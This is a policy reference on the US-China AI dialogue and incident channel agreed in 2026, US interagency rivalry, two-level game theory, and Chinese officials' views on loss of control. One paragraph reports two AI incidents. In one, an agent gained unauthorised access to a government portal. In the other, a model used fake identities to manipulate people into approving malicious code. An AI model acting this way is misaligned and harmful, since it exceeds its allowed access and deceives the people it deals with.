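# US-China talks on AI governance: what a shared understanding would require and what stands in the way

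## What the two governments have agreed so far, and what a shared understanding would be

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have talked on and off about its dangers since 2024. In September 2026, President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and they agreed to formalize those talks. Officials would meet to discuss the risks and benefits of advanced AI (the bilateral dialogue), and each government would have a line for telling the other about an AI incident (the incident channel). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made most of the American side's public statements about both. His Chinese counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

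The public record is thin. The American text on the dialogue and the channel is three sentences long, and much of the rest comes from Bessent's speeches and interviews. Anyone conducting or judging the next round needs to know the exact wording and which claims come from only one side.

### The risks under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this autumn probably won't in a year. Frontier risks are the severe harms that such systems could cause or enable: large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. With cyberattacks and weapons, the usual worry is that someone will misuse the system. Loss of control, which can happen without misuse, means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop or reverse.

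Two cases from this summer show why the last part of that definition matters. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. It also describes an Anthropic model that created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. This behaviour is alarming, but nothing in the account suggests that the companies were unable to stop their systems, so neither case is loss of control in the sense used here. They look more like near misses. The two governments have published nothing that would settle whether Washington should have warned Beijing about either one.

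The incident channel is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or advance notice that lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its forces or technology. The Washington summit produced a second such measure. According to *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of the summit's eight points of consensus from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Because neither arrangement requires anyone to give up a weapon, a chip or a model, both are easier to accept for governments that intend to keep competing, but for the same reason a working hotline is not evidence of restraint.

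### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Unofficial US-China talks on AI began more than four years before official ones. Diplomats distinguish Track 1 talks, between officials who can commit their governments, from Track 2 talks, between non-official experts who can't and who can therefore raise ideas without anyone being held to them. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

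The first Track 1 meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. It ended without a joint statement and no second round followed, in part because the Americans wanted to discuss risks, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss American technology restrictions. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled this agreement as a precedent after this year's Shenzhen meeting.

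Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026), restarted the official track. Four days after the visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, that the two heads of state had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). His answer, as published by Xinhua, included no date, agenda or name of an official in charge. The specialists in the *Forum* on the visit held by Stanford's DigiChina project reasonably found the promise of its new channels "uncertain".

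Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng's team in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). He described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

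The Chinese account of the same day was different. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and Beijing often uses a Xinhua report for this purpose. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is nearly all about trade. It mentions AI only in its closing line and does not mention a proposal. Beijing still agreed to a channel within a week, so the omission was not a refusal. When comparing readouts, it is safer to treat an item that appears in both as probably agreed, and an item that appears in only one as that side's claim until something else confirms it.

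Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. When he met Trump on the 24th, he said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to the translation that ChinaTechNews.com printed. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and described the summit as short on breakthroughs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also described the summit as short on breakthroughs, but cited analysts who credited it with establishing working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

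On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York and went further than anything in the September texts. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. The quotations come from The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because these were prepared remarks by one government's negotiator, they are good evidence of what Washington wants but weaker evidence of what Beijing has accepted.

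Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported both the tighter controls and Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

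Trump made a broader claim, speaking of "joint guardrails" and telling a Fox News reporter that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). The White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked for more information. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Those remarks are compatible with joint regulation but fall well short of announcing it.

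### The words on the dialogue and the channel

The agreement consists of two short texts. The White House published its version late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted. The Chinese government published its own version on 26 September. The Chinese column below follows the official English wording, as ChinaTechNews.com quoted it.

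| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

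The two governments' wording is so close that officials very likely settled it together. The visible difference is the name they use for the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to say "AI".

Both governments promise a "next" exchange, so both count an earlier one as the first. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, places that first dialogue in the United States in September, chaired by He and Bessent, which is consistent with the New York talks. A delegation could fulfil the promise to "exchange views" simply by attending and reading out a prepared statement.

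The wording also changed from the *notification* mechanism Bessent proposed in New York to the *communication* channel the governments announced five days later. A notification mechanism suggests a duty to inform the other government, while a communication channel only provides a means of doing so. Neither government has explained the change, and it may only reflect drafting habit. A negotiator should still find out whether there is a duty to notify, because only then would a government that stays silent about an incident be breaking its word.

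Three things are missing from both texts: who runs the channel, what triggers it, and what follows a warning.

Neither text names a contact office in either government. Bessent and He publicly lead the talks, and UDN reports that officials prepared the next round within the existing trade consultations. But a finance minister's trade team is not an obvious round-the-clock contact for a cyber emergency.

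There is no notification threshold, meaning a rule that says which incidents a government must report. Within hours of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what kinds of notification either side would give. Later descriptions have not settled this. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security and in November of "serious" ones. UDN wrote of major emergencies. Xinhua's English bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), refers to "AI-related incidents", which could include a person using a chatbot to commit fraud. The September texts use no adjective to limit which incidents count.

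Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital network, and officials in Beijing learn of it before Washington does. The September texts give them no number to call and no way to tell whether the incident is serious enough to report. They also wouldn't know how the American side would respond. It might acknowledge the warning and help contain the damage, or it might treat the call as a confession and impose sanctions. The risk of sanctions gives the officials a good reason to delay the call.

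### The November round

Both governments had promised a meeting in or by November. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that their teams had been settling the agenda, participants and topics in online and in-person meetings. This is a single report that quotes no document. Other evidence shows only that people still expected the round late in the month. Brookings scheduled a public discussion for 23 November under the title *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A day later, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still listed the next dialogue for November. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th was therefore probably not the promised round.

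News searches in English and Chinese found no report that the round took place or produced a result. The searches did not cover news published in December, so a late announcement is possible. The officials may have met quietly, since neither government has to publish a readout and the foreign ministry took four days to confirm the May agreement. The round may equally have been postponed. Until either government comments, the November commitment is best treated as unconfirmed, and not yet as evidence that the process is working or has failed.

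The two leaders are next scheduled to meet in December at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Both confirmed in September that they would attend, and it would be their fourth meeting this year. In the September texts, the two governments promised to support each other's summits but did not set any task on AI for the Miami meeting.

### A yardstick for shared understanding

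"We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," Bessent said in New York. That is a reasonable aim, but it is useless as a test of whether the talks have succeeded, because two governments can announce a shared vision at any time and nobody can show that they lack one. Counting meetings is no better, and requiring a treaty would mean calling everything short of one a failure.

From here on, this reference uses its own four-step yardstick, which neither government has adopted. The steps are common terms, a common list of risks, known expectations of conduct, and commitments that can be checked. None of them requires trust or an end to competition, because rivals can understand each other without either. Bessent himself told his November audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

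Having common terms means that officials on both sides use each word for the same thing. For example, both governments could agree on a definition of "AI incident", in English and Chinese, after trying it out on real cases. Each side could take the same ten events from the past year, including the Australian portal, decide separately which were incidents, and compare the results. If they disagreed on four of the ten, they would quickly learn where their definitions differ. The quarrel over "super intelligence" matters less than it seems to, because using two names for one thing is only a nuisance. A warning system can fail if the two sides use the same word for different things, as may well turn out to be the case with "incident".

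A common list of risks would be a document naming the dangers that both governments believe threaten them both. It might include an AI-run attack on a power grid, help for a terrorist group in making a pathogen, and a system that its developers cannot shut down, whichever country the system comes from. Parts of such a list exist. Xi has spoken of misuse and human control, and Bessent of shared risks. But the two governments would not have a common list if each mainly named the other's AI industry. Frudd reported that Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay ahead.

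Known expectations of conduct let each government predict what the other will do in a given situation and know what the other expects of it. In the hospital case above, the expectation might be a call within 24 hours, which the receiving side would not treat as an admission of guilt. For model releases, each government might know what tests the other's developers run and what result would hold a model back. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be a start on this, and Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also concerns conduct, but the two sides have not yet published common terms for it. The steps therefore need not come in order, though a pledge is harder to rely on when its terms have not been defined.

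The most demanding step is making commitments that can be checked. The two governments did this on trade at the Washington summit, where they announced more favourable tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Once they publish the tariff lines, any importer can see whether the rates have come down. Nothing agreed on AI can be checked in this way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

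Checks on AI can begin with steps much less intrusive than inspections of a rival's data centres, which neither side would accept today. The two governments could agree to place a test call on the incident channel on the first Monday of every month, with a named duty officer at each end, and log who answered and how long it took. The log would reveal nothing about either side's models, and after six months both would know whether the channel works.

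## Settling who speaks for the United States

The administration would have to decide which department an American duty officer works for before that officer could answer a test call from Beijing. Treasury leads the talks. Commerce issues the export controls, which the Chinese side has wanted to discuss since Geneva. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force, and the Pentagon is negotiating a separate crisis memorandum with the Chinese military. These offices have different goals, and two of them quarreled publicly in November. Chinese negotiators therefore have to judge whether the American delegation can deliver what it offers.

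### What each department wants

Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint, and he proposed the notification mechanism. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) described him as arguing for modest, voluntary guardrails on AI at home. He also favours tighter limits on China's access to chips. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) contrasted him with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling American chips to China. Bessent can consistently want both a warning line to China and worse chips for it, but this means Beijing's partner in the AI dialogue is helping to write the restrictions that Beijing most wants lifted.

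Commerce's stated policy is tougher than Lutnick's reported views. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, said in May 2025 that the administration would share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", as quoted in Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Commerce also houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a Treasury delegation that wants to compare testing methods with China may need Commerce's experts.

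Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, answer to him. He has sided with Bessent on chips.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States wants "strategic stability" with China and is not trying to strangle it, but insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. He was talking about the relationship in general, not AI. The same article, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, also reports slow progress on the military memorandum that Beijing announced in September, amid differing views within the US administration. This detail comes from a single press report, but it is more useful for planning the incident channel than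 Colby's remarks, because the memorandum concerns a hotline-type measure that both presidents had already endorsed.

### The quarrel over Megaspeed

The November dispute was about Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker. US officials suspect it diverted some to China, which Megaspeed denies. Several departments wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, but Commerce had not done so. Suppliers must get a licence before selling specified goods to a company on the list.

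White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick since autumn 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, which drew on Axios reporting. Rubio drafted a memorandum of security concerns, which Lutnick received in May. On 5 November, in the White House Situation Room, Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed still wasn't on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called this account false and said the two men had no such conversation.

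On 13 November, Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department, telling CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all wanted the listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said. Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

People familiar with the discussions told Axios that Lutnick feared a listing would escalate trade tensions with China. Trump similarly suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations, and added, "I understand both sides of it." ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported those remarks along with Commerce's defence. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia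 for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. The day before Bessent's interview, the White House declared "complete confidence" in Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

Trump did not publicly choose between his two secretaries, so the new chip rule is better evidence of who won. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it just before the Shenzhen summit to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC. Agencies don't normally announce that someone else wrote their regulations. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), read the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed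 over whether to issue the rule at all.

WilmerHale also noted that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for this power, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. A company could cite that history in court, so even the faction that won the argument may have trouble making the result last.

The quarrel also left the policy unclear. In his 13 November interview, Bessent said Trump had been very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the A100, an older model. But the government has licensed sales of the more powerful H200, as VOA reported. A week after the interview, Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. On the same day, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would also accept selling none.

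None of this reporting shows Lutnick opposing the AI dialogue or the incident channel. But the quarrel does show that Treasury can prevail over another department, at least when the NSC supports it. Bessent's claim to speak for the government is probably stronger after November than before, but it depends on the president's support, which he could withdraw at any time.

### What Clayton's task force does

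The press calls Jay Clayton the "AI czar", so a foreign government could easily assume he is the person to contact about AI. On 4 October, Trump named Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists his fellow leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, with no one from Treasury, State or Commerce.

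The Force's work is domestic. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. According to The Wall Street Journal's account of its charter, relayed by Cybernews, the Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents and could respond better under existing law. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, likewise described a focus on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. After the first meeting, Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that the Force had committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

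None of the Force's published tasks concerns the talks with China. Clayton has spoken mostly about competition. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). But in July he had also said that Washington could still work with Beijing economically (Quaggin, *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy*, 2026).

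Clayton's committee on reporting could still be very important to the incident channel, because US officials have to learn of an incident before they can warn Beijing. Clayton himself would be an awkward contact, since Chinese officials would be giving details of an accident to the head of American intelligence. A sensible arrangement would have his committee collect and assess reports at home while a separate office talks to China.

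### What Trump has said about regulation

The departments' disagreements matter less if the president has a settled view that overrides them. On 21 May Trump told reporters that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi in Beijing, but the remark he quoted from Xi was about how well America was doing (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). His later statements are more specific.

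| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Trump's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Social media post before meeting Xi | "I want to leave it exactly where it is"; "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) | Los Angeles Times |
| 29 September | Public remarks | Does not want to work with Xi on governing AI | Cybernews |
| 19 November | APEC meeting, Shenzhen | Opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology | VOA |
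| 19 November | Remarks reported by Fox News | He and Xi both want regulations | Mint |
| 20 November | White House briefing room | "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" | WGCU |

The three November statements can be reconciled, though they look contradictory. "Globalist" suggests rules made by an international body, and "the two of us" plainly means a bargain with one rival. A president can reject international rules and still accept such a bargain. This doesn't fully account for his rejection at APEC of "anything to control or stifle" AI, since any regulation controls something. But he said in the same remarks that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". The most natural reading is that he would accept some rules agreed with Xi and refuse anything resembling a world regulator.

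That distinction does not explain Trump's statements in September. On the 24th, shortly before a bilateral meeting, he ruled out changing anything. Five days later he specifically rejected working with Xi. Either he changed his mind about bilateral rules over the next two months or he spoke imprecisely at least once. WGCU treated the guardrails as a new move for him and noted that he gave no details. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

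Private companies own the most capable American models, so a joint rule on those models would also need a domestic rule that applies to the companies. So far Trump has preferred a voluntary accord, which technology executives signed at the White House in late September. He called it "morally binding". If the administration proposed even one binding safety requirement for American developers, that would be much stronger evidence of a new position than another remark about guardrails. Until then, a negotiator can reasonably treat Trump's words as permission to explore a bilateral arrangement, and should get the limits of that permission in writing.

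### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Oversight will change first. Democratic committee chairs will set the hearing calendar and can subpoena officials, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Anyone who negotiates with China on AI should expect to describe the talks to a hostile committee. Senate Democrats will also be better able to block appointments, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). That could matter if the administration creates a senior post for the talks that requires confirmation.

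New law is harder because Trump keeps his veto and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Some proposals have Republican sponsors. Key4biz's *AI e data center, adesso cosa faranno i dem in USA?* described a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems before deployment.

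Republicans and Democrats agree most on chips. National Law Review ranked chip export controls and children's online safety among the measures most likely to become law. The House has already passed a bill on remote access to chips, and members of both parties have demanded explanations from Commerce over Megaspeed. Beijing's negotiators will probably face a Congress more willing than the last one to regulate American AI companies, but even less willing to accept a trade of chips for safety promises.

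The companies are divided along similar lines. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for federal guardrails. Before the September summit, AI industry leaders urged Trump to pursue a safety framework with Xi. Jensen Huang, former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to keep selling its chips to China. Lab leaders therefore have reasons to support a safety deal, and chipmakers have reasons to want it to cover trade. Lab employees and other AI researchers have influence mainly through public warnings, and Cybernews reported that recent ones alarmed lawmakers in both parties. Those warnings describe the technology's dangers but don't specify what American negotiators should offer Beijing.

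### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) explained how divisions like these affect a negotiation. He pictured each leader playing at two tables. At the international table, Level I, negotiators bargain towards a tentative agreement. At the domestic table, Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam called this decision ratification, and he used the term for much more than a Senate vote. A government agency, an industry or a trade union can defeat an agreement by refusing to carry out its part. Ratification does not require a democracy either. Putnam's example was the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

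A negotiator's win-set is the range of international agreements that domestic institutions and supporters would accept. Putnam defined it by imagining a yes-or-no vote in which constituents compare the proposed deal with no deal. They cannot amend the deal, because the other government would have to agree to any change. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. A win-set shrinks when constituents think they would lose little if the talks failed. This is a problem for AI safety, because constituents see little need for an incident channel until an incident happens.

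An invented example with three American factions shows how this works. Chip hawks accept any deal that leaves export controls and technical secrets alone. A business faction accepts any deal that puts no new legal duties on American companies. Safety-minded legislators accept any deal that makes AI somewhat safer, provided China gets no additional chips. Real factions overlap and change their minds, but these three resemble the positions above closely enough to be useful.

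| Possible deal | Chip hawks | Business faction | Safety legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Each government may warn the other of an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: Each government must warn the other, and companies must report incidents to their own government | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: Deal A, plus more chip sales to China | No | Yes | No |
| D: Experts from each country test the other's models before release | No | No | Yes |

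If all three factions have to agree, only the voluntary channel (deal A) passes. The legislators would prefer a duty to warn, but they vote for the voluntary channel because the alternative is no deal. If two factions are enough, the duty to warn (deal B) passes as well. More chip sales and joint testing fail under either rule.

Suppose Beijing would accept A or C but refuses any duty to disclose. The two win-sets then overlap only at A, so that is the deal the governments can make. If Beijing refused every deal without chips, the win-sets would not overlap, and even a friendly summit would not change that.

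In this example, different promises would need different people's consent. The president could probably set up a voluntary channel on his own authority, but compulsory reporting by companies would need a statute, which would require the support of 60 senators and his own signature. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, criticised Putnam's account of ratification as underdeveloped and proposed treating governments as agents of domestic principals who vary with time and place. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used new archival evidence to challenge the theory more broadly. These criticisms are a good reason not to use the model to predict what Washington will do, but negotiators can still use it to prepare a list of who could block each proposed promise.

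### How division can hurt and help

The obvious harm is to credibility. Putnam distinguished a government that breaks its word because it gains by cheating from one that does so because it couldn't get the promise approved at home. He called the second case involuntary defection. In trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. To the other government, an involuntary defection may look exactly like a deliberate one.

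Bessent would run this risk if he promised Beijing a pause in new chip controls in return for cooperation on incidents. Even if he meant it, Congress could still pass a tougher law, and Chinese officials would have little reason to care which branch of government was responsible.

A divided government can keep its promises if it chooses them carefully. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, despite strong opposition at home. Germany and Japan carried out their commitments more than six months before he acted on his, so he could have reneged, but he kept his promise. During the talks, the Americans had worked hard to explain what Carter could and couldn't deliver.

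Division at home can even help a negotiator get better terms, because someone who can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home" is hard to pressure into concessions. Putnam credited this insight to the strategist Thomas Schelling and gave the example of the Panama Canal talks, in which the Americans repeatedly reminded Panama that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But a negotiator who is too constrained at home can't sign anything the other side would accept.

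Bessent could do this on chips by pointing to the incoming Congress and saying that the terms on offer now are the best available. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter controls and that "Beijing is sensing there might be a storm coming" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

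The tactic is much weaker when the obstacle is another cabinet member, because Trump can overrule Lutnick or Bessent and Chinese officials know it. The Straits Times described Beijing's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen as a way around the officials behind the chip curbs. In the same report, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration. Putnam also anticipated this when he wrote that a negotiator may find "silent allies" at the opponent's domestic table.

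He also used arithmetic to show that a divided government may be able to accept more deals than a united one. Suppose 45 percent of constituents would accept only deal X, another 45 percent only deal Y, and the other 10 percent would take either over no deal. Each deal then gets 55 percent and passes. If 90 percent would accept only X and 10 percent would still take either, X passes unanimously and Y gets just 10 percent. The united government has a clearer position but can accept only one deal instead of two.

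For the incident channel, the harm to credibility is the bigger concern. Having its hands tied helps a government bargain when one side's gain is the other's loss, but a warning system leaves little to bargain over. Its value depends on each side expecting the other to answer the call and then do what it promised. On this subject, Washington would gain more from being predictable than from being hard to bargain with.

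### What an observer could check

An outsider can't see into the Situation Room, but can see whether the administration has done four fairly ordinary things.

The United States could name a lead agency for the talks and an office to run the channel. Bessent is generally recognised as the lead, but an arrangement that depends on one man may end when he leaves. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on "who will be staffing it" and on how much each government prioritised it. It would be a good sign if the same office appeared in two successive readouts.

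A written mandate would set out which subjects the delegation may discuss, whether those include chips, and who must approve a promise in advance. The administration could keep the text classified and still confirm to Congress that it exists. The mandate should settle the delegation's authority but leave the outcome open, since Putnam warned that binding instructions can rule out deals that both countries would have accepted. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS News report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Senators could ask him then who now decides chip policy.

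The list of delegates would show whether technical staff are taking part. Trade officials can agree to compare safety tests, but they are unlikely to know whether a Chinese test measures the same thing as an American one. If the delegation includes people whose job is to evaluate models, from NIST or elsewhere, the administration is probably preparing for detailed work. Their presence would also suggest that Treasury and Commerce can still cooperate on AI while they argue about chips.

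Finally, an observer can ask whether existing law is enough for the United States to keep each promise. The administration can answer the phone without an act of Congress, but it would probably need one to make American companies disclose their incidents or hold back a model that fails a test. Evidence that it could keep a promise of the second kind would be a bill with both Republican and Democratic sponsors and a White House statement that Trump would sign it.

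## Finding out how Chinese officials, scientists and companies see frontier risks

Even with a clear mandate, an American delegation would need to know what its Chinese counterparts are worried about. As of late 2026, China's president, internet regulator and foreign ministry have all talked publicly about AI getting out of human control. The delegation could easily arrive with the badly outdated belief that a few Chinese scientists take frontier risks seriously and almost nobody else in the country has thought about them. Awareness does vary between groups, but they seem to differ more in how high they rank the danger.

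The evidence should be read with some care, because officials choose their public words deliberately and companies decide what to disclose. English-language readers also get much of their information from one newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, is well informed, but it also organises safety forums in China and tests models, so it has some incentive to see progress.

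### Xi and the senior leadership

Xi made his clearest statement in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time. He said the authorities should pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese regulators use "derivative" for a category of risks that includes AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics and, at the extreme, AI escaping human control. Xi's use of the regulators' term suggests that their work had reached him.

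Xi had said much less the year before. When he met Trump in the autumn of 2025, he spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI without elaborating, and the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI (AI Safety in China). Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, had already gone further in early 2025, when he told an audience in Davos that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can confidently press the accelerator (AI Safety in China).

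Xi's prepared remarks matter because official talks need a "green light from the top in China", as Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A Chinese official who raises loss of control at a meeting is now repeating what Xi has said publicly. Nobody can tell from the remarks what Xi privately expects AI to do.

### What the regulators have put in writing

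The best evidence of officials' views is a series of documents called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Beijing's main regulator for online services, data and AI, guides the project. A standards committee known as TC260 writes the text and has published a new version every September since 2024. The wording changes from year to year, so readers can track what officials were prepared to say about loss of control.

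In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, Framework 2.0, it added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

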